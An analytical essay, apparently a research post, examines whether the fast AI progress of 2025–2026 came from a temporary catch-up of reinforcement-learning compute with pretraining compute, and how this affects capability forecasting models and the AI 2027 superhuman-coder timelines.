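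The latest scores are consistent with this. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a record score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. A line rising 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5 would reach 166 in September 2026, so GPT-6 Astra is roughly on the fast trend. The comparison is not exact because Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in the data behind the 14-point trend and 162 in Lee's figures.

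Time horizons also lengthened faster than some well-informed forecasters expected. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. By March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, as Cotra acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whereas an increase from five hours to 12, or 1.3 doublings, would take about five months at the four-month pace.

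Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview may have been a further acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compared it with several trends. The model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of ECI, but its score was roughly on trend when converted to Epoch AI's scale. Todd's best guess was that the results differ because Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's index.

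Todd considered four explanations for the jump. It could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it can't repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. Models could also be learning general agentic skills, or AI could already be making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd found the fluke and the one-off increase in compute most plausible. The increase in compute would be another catch-up, in model size instead of RL.

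Todd proposed testing whether the acceleration was real by checking whether the next one or two big releases scored above trend on ECI. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored only about half a point above a straight line through the record scores of reasoning models. On Anthropic's index, however, the faster pace has lasted. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on the index had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI assistance probably drove much of the gain, but cited no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

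METR released its newest trend data two weeks later. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

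Kokotajlo's window of a year or two runs to the end of 2027, and Ord expected appreciable slowing only from 2027, so both forecasts could still come true. It now looks unlikely that the faster pace ended as soon as leading companies approached parity, in 2025 or early 2026.

### Why continued speed does not settle the cause

Even if the gains from RL shrank in 2026, the overall pace of progress could have stayed high because other inputs contributed more. In the rough calculation for constant returns, slower growth in RL compute cut RL's contribution from 0.9 to 0.18 times the old pace of progress. To keep the total at 1.9 times the old pace, the other inputs would have to contribute 72% more than before.

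That is a large increase, but it has several possible causes in 2026, including a sharp improvement in OpenAI's pretraining. Anthropic may have trained much larger models, and AI tools may have made researchers more productive. Some of these changes would also make RL work better. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, so the contributions of pretraining and RL do not simply add.

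The same data therefore fit very different explanations. RL might still be producing most of the gains because better algorithms and environments made up for slower growth in compute. Or gains from RL might have flattened just as gains from pretraining recovered, which would fit Greenblatt's picture of one advance taking over from another. In that case, progress could slow suddenly if the pretraining gains also turned out to be a catch-up. Greenblatt argued that fixing badly run training is unlikely to yield more than a fourfold increase in effective compute, or about half a year of progress.

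Better evidence would come from comparing the capabilities of models that share a base model but received different amounts of RL, or of models with equal pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o3 offer one such comparison. A series of these comparisons through 2026 would show whether RL was still improving capabilities as much as it did in 2025, but companies have not published enough information to put that series together.

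The cause of the fast pace matters less for forecasts of the next year or so. The pace continued while growth in RL compute probably slowed at some companies, which is a good reason to use it as the central assumption for these short-term forecasts. Extending that assumption to 2030 also requires a view about what will keep the pace going.

### Measures near their limits

A test becomes less informative when models pass nearly all of it. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that its revised set contained relatively few tasks the newest models could not do. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. If the doubling time returned from four months to seven, the horizon after a year would be 2.4 times shorter than if the four-month pace had continued. A single estimate this imprecise could not detect that slowdown, and could equally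 well miss an acceleration.

The evidence from Claude Opus 4.6 for a further speed-up depended on which success rate a forecaster used. Todd put the model's 50% horizon at 14 hours, slightly above trend, but its 80% horizon at only about one hour, on trend or slightly below.

METR's estimates of doubling times are more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that changes all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time.

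The slope could still be biased if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, an untested concern that Kokotajlo had also raised. Skilled people finish sooner, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. METR would then have underestimated the horizons of recent models most, and true growth would be faster than measured.

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about five minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4.5's was a little over half an hour in February 2025, so models crossed most of the easy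 range in those two years. This suggests that METR's chart exaggerates the progress made around the arrival of reasoning models. Growth since then has been in the harder range, which makes it more impressive and is some evidence against a one-time jump.

Another problem is that companies use RL to train models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. All three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. The same training could have raised all three, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Results vary even within these two fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of ECI but scored 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167.

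METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results do not show how quickly such skills are improving, because that would require comparable scores from older models. Knowing the trend would be especially valuable for forecasts of automated AI research, where choosing what to investigate is part of the work. For now, the evidence for a lasting faster pace is much better for tasks with checkable answers than for the rest of a researcher's job.

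## Whether forecasting models may add the two kinds of compute together

A forecaster can extend a trend without knowing what causes it, but structural models derive future capabilities from inputs such as spending, chips and research. The best-known ones combine all training compute into a single total, called effective compute, and predict that a milestone will be reached when this total passes an estimated requirement. They therefore count one FLOP of RL the same as one FLOP of pretraining. This shortcut is reasonable when compute for both stages grows at the same rate, but while RL compute is catching up with pretraining compute, it can make a temporary source of progress look permanent.

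### One number and one requirement

The approach goes back to Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which estimated how much compute developers would need to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. The main estimates assume a model that does about ten times as much computation per second as a human brain. To get the total training compute, Cotra multiplied the compute per second of the model's experience by the number of seconds per data point and the number of data points, which grows with the size of the model.

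The length of a data point, or "effective horizon length", is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. One of Cotra's examples is a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person does. It has 3 billion parameters, uses 10¹¹ FLOP a second and needs an hour of play per data point. The formula gives about 65 billion data points and a total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each data point needed only one second of play, the total would be 3,600 times smaller.

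RL affects the calculation through this horizon length. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every token, but a model that learns a long task through RL may get none until the end. Cotra's median requirement is about 10³¹ FLOP for a typical horizon of half a minute, 3 × 10³⁴ for nine hours and 10³⁸ for a year. Cotra called the horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty in these estimates.

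Cotra also anticipated much of how language models are trained today. In a customer service example, developers train a language model on internet text, adapt it to transcripts of calls and then improve it with RL based on human ratings. For programming, Cotra suggested RL that rewards code for running without errors and passing tests. Cotra's forecasting model averages the horizons in such mixtures. If nine-tenths of the data points take one second and the rest take 10,000 seconds, the effective horizon is about 1,000 seconds.

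The effective horizon can depend heavily on the mixture of task lengths. In one version, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. So biological anchors accounts for the compute RL needs. But it produces one total for a finished training run and cannot represent a few years in which RL compute grows far faster than pretraining compute.

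Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, extended Cotra's approach into the Full Takeoff Model. It calculates the effective compute of the largest training run as a product:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and software, so their growth rates add. Software here means how much more each FLOP achieves than it did in 2020. In an example from Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, and software and FLOP per dollar each grow at 40%. Effective compute then grows by about half an order of magnitude a year and takes 13 years to increase a millionfold.

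The Full Takeoff Model uses a range of effective compute requirements instead of a single threshold. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 4 orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI able to do a fifth of them. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the largest training run determines how much work AI can automate, and automation speeds up the economy and research on hardware and software.

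Davidson lists data and environments among the inputs that the model leaves out. RL appears in the full report only as evidence about how much harder some tasks are than others. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar learned largely through RL and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. OpenAI's GPT-1, a language model of similar size, took 10¹⁹. Davidson reasoned that if some jobs need RL and others need only text prediction, the gap in training compute between the easiest and hardest jobs could exceed 4 orders of magnitude. RL therefore raises the compute requirement for some tasks, but it has no separate compute budget or growth rate in the model.

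Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects a similar account of AI development to a model of the world economy. Its two compute inputs are training and inference, rather than pretraining and RL. Together they determine which tasks AI can automate and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. Epoch AI lists among the model's limitations that it leaves out data and reduces all algorithmic progress to a single dimension, which ignores the possibility that an improvement helps more at one scale than at another.

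Adding together the compute from each training stage caused little error when Cotra and Davidson built their models, because the stages other than pretraining were a small part of the total. In a newsletter post written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI estimated that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of total training compute when legislators were drafting the EU's AI Act.

### A version with two inputs

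A small formula shows what can go wrong once that remainder starts growing quickly. It is only an illustration, and none of these forecasters uses it:

K = a·log₁₀(P) + b·log₁₀(R)

A tenfold increase in pretraining compute, P, adds a to capability, K, and a tenfold increase in RL compute, R, adds b. Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that one order of magnitude more pretraining compute adds about as much capability as three orders of magnitude more RL compute, so b ≈ a/3.

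Before parity, pretraining compute grows by 0.6 OOMs a year and RL compute by 3. Each OOM of pretraining compute adds a and each OOM of RL compute adds a/3, so yearly progress is 0.6a + a = 1.6a. After parity, both grow by 0.6 OOMs a year, so RL adds only 0.2a and the total falls to 0.8a. Yearly progress from compute halves, even though each tenfold increase brings the same gain as before.

Better algorithms make the percentage drop smaller. If they are worth another 0.5 OOMs of pretraining compute a year throughout, total progress falls from 2.1 to 1.3 OOMs a year, or by 38%. A milestone that needs 4 OOMs more effective compute would be 23 months away at the faster pace and 37 months at the slower one.

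The size of the drop depends on the exchange rate between the stages, which is uncertain:

| RL increase that matches one OOM of pretraining | Progress a year before parity | Progress a year after parity | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 OOMs | 3.1a | 1.5a | 52% |
| 2 OOMs | 2.6a | 1.4a | 46% |
| 3 OOMs (Ord) | 2.1a | 1.3a | 38% |
| 4 OOMs | 1.85a | 1.25a | 32% |

Anyone who thinks Ord was too pessimistic about RL should expect progress to peak at a faster rate, then slow more sharply once RL compute catches up with pretraining compute. If RL contributed more during the catch-up, then more of the progress in that period depended on growth in RL compute that could not last.

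If RL also reached a ceiling at parity and added nothing more, every row would end at 1.1a. At Ord's exchange rate, the ceiling would remove another 0.2a a year, while the slowdown in compute growth has already removed 0.8a. For a forecaster who accepts that rate, the date when fast RL growth ends matters more than the shape of the curve afterwards.

The formula is crude. It can't describe a model with no RL, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. It also adds the two contributions, although Shen and colleagues' chess results suggest that they reinforce each other. Its main prediction, a slowdown after parity, had not come true by late 2026. If 2.1a corresponds to the recent pace of about 15 ECI points a year, progress after parity should be about 9 points a year. Other inputs may have made up most of the missing 0.8a.

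### How RL growth can pass for better algorithms

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so a common way to estimate it is to measure how much capabilities have improved, subtract the part that growth in compute explains, and attribute the rest to algorithms. This method gives wrong estimates when a small part of total compute is growing a thousandfold a year.

Suppose a forecaster knows the correct value of a from the years before reasoning models, but counts only total compute, P + R. Algorithms really contribute 0.5a a year throughout. With Ord's exchange rate, the calculation gives these results:

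| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Growth in total compute, OOMs a year | Actual progress a year | Progress credited to algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from 0.1% to 1% | 0.61 | 2.1a | 1.5a |
| Rising from 1% to 10% | 0.69 | 2.1a | 1.4a |
| Rising from 10% to 100% | 1.22 | 2.1a | 0.9a |
| Steady at 100% | 0.60 | 1.3a | 0.7a |

While RL compute is still below 10% of pretraining compute, its growth barely changes the total, so the forecaster concludes that algorithms contribute about three times as much as they really do. The model fits the data perfectly while RL is catching up with pretraining, so this mistake causes no trouble until the forecaster extrapolates past parity. The forecaster then adds 1.5a for algorithmic progress to 0.6a for compute and predicts 2.1a per year, when the true figure is 1.3a.

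The mistake shrinks as RL nears parity, because RL is then large enough to affect total compute. But total compute would then have to grow 17-fold a year instead of the usual fourfold, so RL growth would probably slow before reaching that point. After parity, the forecaster still credits algorithms with 0.2a too much. This excess is RL's ordinary contribution, and it is harmless because it continues for as long as compute keeps growing.

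RL on language models was itself an algorithmic advance, so it may seem odd to call this a mistake. Epoch AI measured it as one in an analysis published almost a year after o1. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models, used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's scores, and divided that by the compute GPT-4o actually had. The result, called a "compute-equivalent gain", was about 9x on a set of graduate-level science questions. Across the mathematics and science tests and the model pairs that Epoch AI tried, the central estimate was around 10x, although the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute.

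That tenfold gain combines the discovery of a method, growth in the compute spent on it, and longer thinking when people use the model. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI found that reasoning training and extended thinking contributed roughly equally, which for a 10x gain would mean about 3x from each. The estimates are rough, partly because Epoch AI had to guess which models shared a base and because the curve leaves out improvements in pretraining methods.

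Labelling the gain "algorithmic" is harmless in a description of the past, but in a forecast it implies that gains of the same size will keep arriving at the same rate. Companies can't discover reasoning models or raise RL from 1% of pretraining compute to parity a second time, so other advances would have to replace those gains. Greenblatt's view that steady trends consist of many such advances gives some reason to expect a replacement, and a forecaster could defend the higher rate on those grounds. But a regression on past data can't establish that those future discoveries will happen.

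An unnamed reviewer of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model made a related criticism in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer argued that writing out a chain of thought is a qualitative advance that the usual measures of compute savings can't capture, and thought some new trick of this kind might bring AI "over the finish line" within a few years, much sooner than the model predicted.

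The reviewer also questioned whether forecasting models should treat software progress as a constant multiplier on compute. Experiments with two types of neural network, the older LSTM and the transformer behind today's language models, showed that the transformer's errors fall faster as compute grows. Going from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would make the transformer's advantage about 150 times larger, so a constant multiplier measured at the smaller scale would be too small at the larger one. RL would cause the opposite error if its curve were shallower than that of pretraining. A multiplier estimated when RL used little compute would then be too large once RL used as much compute as pretraining.

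*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a later analysis by a forecaster named Crox, who used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Crox found that Cotra and Davidson had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, which is a good reason to raise the growth rate in their older models. But if part of the higher estimate rests on capability gains in 2024 and 2025, it may include the RL catch-up, which should not continue indefinitely.

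### When one number is good enough

The best argument for adding the two kinds of compute together is that a company runs both stages on the same chips, so it can move compute to whichever stage gains more from it. At the best split, one more FLOP helps equally in either stage, so it makes sense to add them.

In the two-input formula, the gain from one extra FLOP is proportional to a/P for pretraining and b/R for RL. When RL compute is 1% of pretraining compute, an extra FLOP of RL adds 33 times as much as an extra FLOP of pretraining. At 10%, it adds 3.3 times as much. The gains are equal when RL compute is a third of pretraining compute, or 25% of the total. When RL and pretraining use equal compute, an extra FLOP of RL adds only a third as much.

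If the company then keeps the split constant, the two-input formula turns into a one-input formula:

K = (a + b)·log₁₀(C) + constant

With Ord's exchange rate, each tenfold increase in total training compute, C, adds 4a/3. At 0.6 OOMs a year, that gives yearly progress of 0.8a, which matches the figure for compute after parity. The same simplification works for any constant split between the two kinds of compute, including one at parity, though a poor split lowers the constant term.

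Forecasters already rely on similar reasoning within pretraining. Pretraining compute depends on both model size and the amount of text, and a very large model trained on too little text would perform badly for its compute. A single compute figure works because developers usually increase both. RL and pretraining might settle into a similar relationship. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the best RL share rose only slowly as budgets grew, so a forecasting model that assumes a constant split would approximate it well.

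Combining the two kinds of compute into a single number is also more defensible for distant or highly uncertain milestones. At Ord's exchange rate, the millionfold increase in RL compute up to October 2025 equals 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of pretraining compute. Cotra's median requirements for short and long horizons differ by 7 OOMs, so a one-time shift of 2 would hardly change that forecast. The shift matters much more for a forecast of automated AI research before 2030, because 2 OOMs take almost two years at 1.1 OOMs a year, the combined pace of pretraining and algorithms in the illustration.

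### What the sum leaves out

The first reasoning models used much less compute for RL than for pretraining. Epoch AI's post with Google DeepMind compares GPT-4o with o1, which Epoch AI believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. o1 scored 77% on the graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on hard problems from high-school mathematics competitions, up from 50%. The reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Epoch AI argues that the same amount of extra pretraining would have made almost no difference. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved even more, from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition, with RL compute equal to a fifth of its base model's pretraining compute.

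Some of o1's gain came from longer thinking, so the comparison overstates what the training achieved alone. It is still strong evidence that a FLOP of early RL improved the model far more than a FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI's own compute estimates add the two stages without weighting them. These totals are suitable for measuring how much hardware a company used, but they don't explain well why o1 was so much better.

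The two stages also improve different skills. Epoch AI found that reasoning models showed essentially no improvement over ordinary ones on about 10% of the benchmarks where it could compare them. They were little better at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction, but they gained more than five percentage points on most other tests. Even between two tests where reasoning helps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute-equivalent gain was four times larger on competition mathematics than on science questions.

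No single exchange rate fits every kind of task. For mathematics, b may be well above a/3, and for fiction it may be close to zero. A forecast of when AI will do all of a company's coding should probably use a high value of b, since tests can check code automatically. A forecast that depends on AI choosing research directions should use a lower value, unless RL on checkable tasks also improves judgement. The same total effective compute could then be enough for the coding milestone but too little for the research milestone, depending on how the company divided it between the two kinds.

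Different limits on data could also keep the split between pretraining and RL from stabilizing. Pretraining needs text, and Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough for a training run many OOMs larger than Grok 4's. RL needs suitable tasks. If text runs short first, a becomes smaller while b stays the same, and companies should give RL a growing share of compute. If suitable tasks run short first, RL's share should fall. In either case, the progress from additional compute could change even if total compute kept growing at a constant rate.

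The quantities being added are also less clear than they look. Companies also use compute to generate training text with existing models, to train the reward models that grade attempts during RL, and to train large "teacher" models from which smaller ones learn. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. A count of pretraining and RL compute can miss all of this. While RL compute is catching up with pretraining compute, a forecasting model that treats them as two inputs is better than one with a single input, but it still doesn't fully account for training.

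FLOP also differ in how much chip time they take. During RL, the model writes its attempts one token at a time, which generally uses chips less efficiently than processing existing text. If RL gets a third as many FLOP from each hour of chip time, it takes as much chip time as pretraining when it uses only a third as many FLOP. A company could then run out of room to scale up RL quickly well before RL matched pretraining in its published FLOP figures.

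By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved away from effective compute as the main measure in its model, which now displays ECI by default. It did so partly because effective compute can't be defined without a measure of capability. Measuring how much compute a better algorithm saves requires comparing two equally capable models, and therefore deciding what "equally capable" means. The group also wrote that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability seemed "increasingly fraught".

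The change affects the scale more than the structure. In the AI Futures Model, ECI is a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, and the group sets that function to match the current score of 161 and the current pace of 15 points a year. Each OOM of training compute adds a fixed number of points, and software research supplies the rest. The model still doesn't represent RL separately, so if RL catch-up were still contributing to those 15 points, the model would count it as software progress and project it forward.

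How much this matters depends on when the growth rate was measured. A rate measured in mid-2026 includes little of the catch-up if the leading companies were already close to parity by then. A rate based on 2024 and 2025, when RL compute was growing fastest, probably includes a lot of it.

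## How the AI 2027 forecasts build in fast gains

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025, so the growth rates in its forecasts come largely from the period when RL compute was rising fastest. The scenario also assumes that RL on longer tasks helps speed up progress further in 2027. Both choices lead the forecasts to put the superhuman coder earlier, and the calculations are simple enough that we can work out by how much.

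### The path to a superhuman coder

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 speeds up the company's progress on algorithms by 50%. Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but does badly at simple tasks with many steps, such as beating a video game it has never played.

OpenBrain trains its next model, Agent-2, to overcome this weakness. It spends billions of dollars paying people to record themselves doing long tasks. By January 2027 it is also training Agent-2 almost continuously with RL on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks.

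Agent-3 follows in March 2027, after two breakthroughs. The model can now reason without writing its thoughts down as text. It also learns, through RL, to match its own most compute-intensive work with less compute. This method used to require tasks whose results could be checked automatically, but in the scenario models can now evaluate more subjective work well enough to apply it there too.

In AI 2027, Agent-3 is the superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times. Bottlenecks elsewhere in research limit the overall speedup in algorithmic progress to 4x. OpenBrain then uses the new coding labour to build RL environments for skills that Agent-3 still lacks, such as choosing good experiments. RL therefore matters both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, and both times it has to work on long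 or hard-to-grade tasks, for which companies have published very few training curves.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explains why Kokotajlo found such an early date plausible in 2024. Kokotajlo thought AI was very good at most things except long-horizon agency, the ability to make progress over many steps, notice mistakes and switch approach when necessary. Companies had not yet done much training aimed at this, so he thought scaling it up by a few orders of magnitude might be enough. Three orders of magnitude would take one year at RL's early pace, but five years once RL reaches compute parity. His argument therefore depends heavily on how soon that happens.

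### The compute behind the scenario

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, projected that the leading company's total compute would grow 3.4x a year. Dean also estimated how the company would divide its training compute between pretraining and post-training, which here consists mainly of RL for reasoning and agency. Multiplying Dean's yearly budgets by these shares gives the following amounts:

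| Year | Training compute, FLOP | Post-training share | Post-training compute, FLOP | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 40% | 4 × 10²⁶ | |
| 2025 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 50% | 2 × 10²⁷ | 5x |
| 2026 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 60% | 1 × 10²⁸ | 4.8x |
| 2027 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 90–95% | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 2.7x |

Post-training therefore reaches parity with pretraining in 2025, and by 2027 the company does no large pretraining runs. Post-training compute grows about 64-fold over the three years, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. If long-horizon agency needs several more orders of magnitude of training, the rest has to come from better algorithms or moving RL compute from short tasks to long ones.

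Dean calls this part of the supplement a best guess, not an informed forecast. The 2024 figure looks high because it is more than 600 times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1's RL stage. If OpenAI's real figure was much lower, RL had more room to catch up after April 2025 than Dean's numbers imply. The supplement does include the slowdown in RL compute growth that could flatten gains, but the timeline calculations don't use it.

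AI 2027's training compute totals were also high compared with what some companies used. Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, which is 40 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that, according to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below.

### Extending the time horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. Their definition requires that an AI company be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

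The first method, time-horizon extension, extrapolates METR's trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 to calculate when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median estimate of the required horizon is about 1.5 work-months (240 hours), with an 80% range from 16 hours to two work-years. Lifland's median is ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland set it so high mainly because real work lacks the clear feedback of METR's tasks, and because METR's human testers were not the best experts and did not know the code beforehand.

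Recent RL progress affects two of the inputs, one of which is the current doubling time. METR's long-run estimate was 7 months, but its data from 2024 onwards gave 3.5 months, and a similar measure on SWE-bench Verified had doubled every 2.5 months since late 2023. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a median of 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9. They acknowledged that the longer trends were more robust but gave more weight to the faster recent ones.

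The other input is whether the doubling time will change. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays constant, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The empirical argument for superexponential growth was that the doubling time had fallen from 7 months to 3.5, possibly because of more training in agency. The conceptual argument was that, at least for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

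The speedup therefore counts twice, because it shortens the first doubling and also raises the probability that later doublings will be shorter still. Counting it twice is reasonable if agency training keeps making each further doubling easier. But if the speedup came from RL compute catching up with pretraining, both adjustments make the forecast too early. METR's original report warned that agency training might be a one-time boost, after which growth would slow.

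A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Going from 15 minutes to 1.5 work-months takes about ten doublings, and going to ten work-years takes about 16. Without any other adjustments, the dates are:

| Doubling time | 1.5 work-months (Jurkovic) | 10 work-years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Constant 7 months | January 2031 | September 2034 |
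| 4.5 months, then 10% less each time | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| 7 months, then 10% less each time | about the end of 2028 | December 2029 |

With Jurkovic's requirement, the superhuman coder is forecast for August 2027. Removing the superexponential growth, so that the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, delays it by 16 months. Lengthening the doubling time to the long-run 7 months adds another 25 months, for a total delay of 41 months, to January 2031.

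Someone can accept the conceptual argument for superexponential growth and still think that the RL catch-up was temporary. The last row of the table fits that view best, and its date is about 16 months later than the one the AI 2027 assumptions give. The date also depends on when the slowdown starts. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months until the end of 2026 and every 7 months after that, it reaches 1.5 work-months in January 2030.

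Lifland and Jurkovic also mention in a footnote that each longer horizon might require a lot of training on tasks of that length. If an attempt at a task twice as long takes twice as much compute, and every doubling of the horizon takes the same number of attempts, then RL compute that grows fourfold a year is enough for two doublings a year, or one every six months. Thousandfold growth would allow ten. This is only an illustration, since better algorithms could reduce the number of attempts, but it shows how parity could bring the doubling time back close to its long-run value.

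The full simulation adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models internally than they have released. It also lets AI speed up research along the way, so that by the time the superhuman coder arrives, algorithmic progress is 5.5 times faster in Jurkovic's median estimate and 8.5 times faster in Lifland's. This feedback had a large effect. Lifland's original median from this method was August 2027, earlier than every date in the ten-year column.

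### Benchmarks and gaps

The second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would score 1.5, which is roughly what they thought the best human could achieve with eight hours per task. A curve fitted to past scores put this in 2026, and each forecaster then chose a range partly by judgement. They then estimated how much further AI would have to improve to do a company's real coding work, measuring each gap in months of progress at the 2024 rate:

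| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

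The column for FutureSearch, a forecasting company, combines the views of two professional forecasters. The sums are only a rough guide, because adding medians does not generally give the median of the total.

This method depends less on a single trend, but recent RL progress still affects its forecast. For the gap in handling longer tasks, it uses a doubling time of 0.5 to 18 months. The median is three months, shorter than the first method's 4.5, partly because growth might already have sped up by the time AI reaches the RE-Bench target. The method also measures gaps in months of progress at the 2024 pace. If that pace was unusually fast because companies had just begun to scale up RL, a gap of 40 "2024 months" will take longer than 40 months to cross once that boost ends, unless something else replaces it.

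FutureSearch and Jurkovic disagree most about working without ready-made feedback, where FutureSearch's gap is six times Jurkovic's. Jurkovic thought it plausible that RL on easily checked tasks would generalise well to other tasks. The FutureSearch forecasters doubted that human-level planning would arrive soon without readily available feedback. They also warned that AI might need synthetic training data for very complex projects, and that this data could be extremely hard to produce. The disagreement is largely about whether RL will keep working as tasks become harder to grade.

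In Lifland and Jurkovic's second method, growth in total compute halves from 2029, because companies would struggle to keep increasing their spending at the same rate. But neither of their methods includes a separate slowdown when RL reaches parity, which Dean expected in 2025.

### The spread of forecasts and the May revision

The scenario's superhuman coder in March 2027 was earlier than most of the forecasters' own medians:

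| Forecast, with 80% range | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The last row includes factors outside the two methods, such as geopolitics and the wider economy. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028. In November 2025 the group added a note to AI 2027 explaining that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can fall years before the median when a distribution has a long tail of later dates.

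Within weeks of the forecasts' release, on 7 May 2025, Lifland revised both methods after suggestions from Peter Johnson, a reader. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 with time-horizon extension, and from December 2028 to March 2030 with benchmarks-and-gaps.

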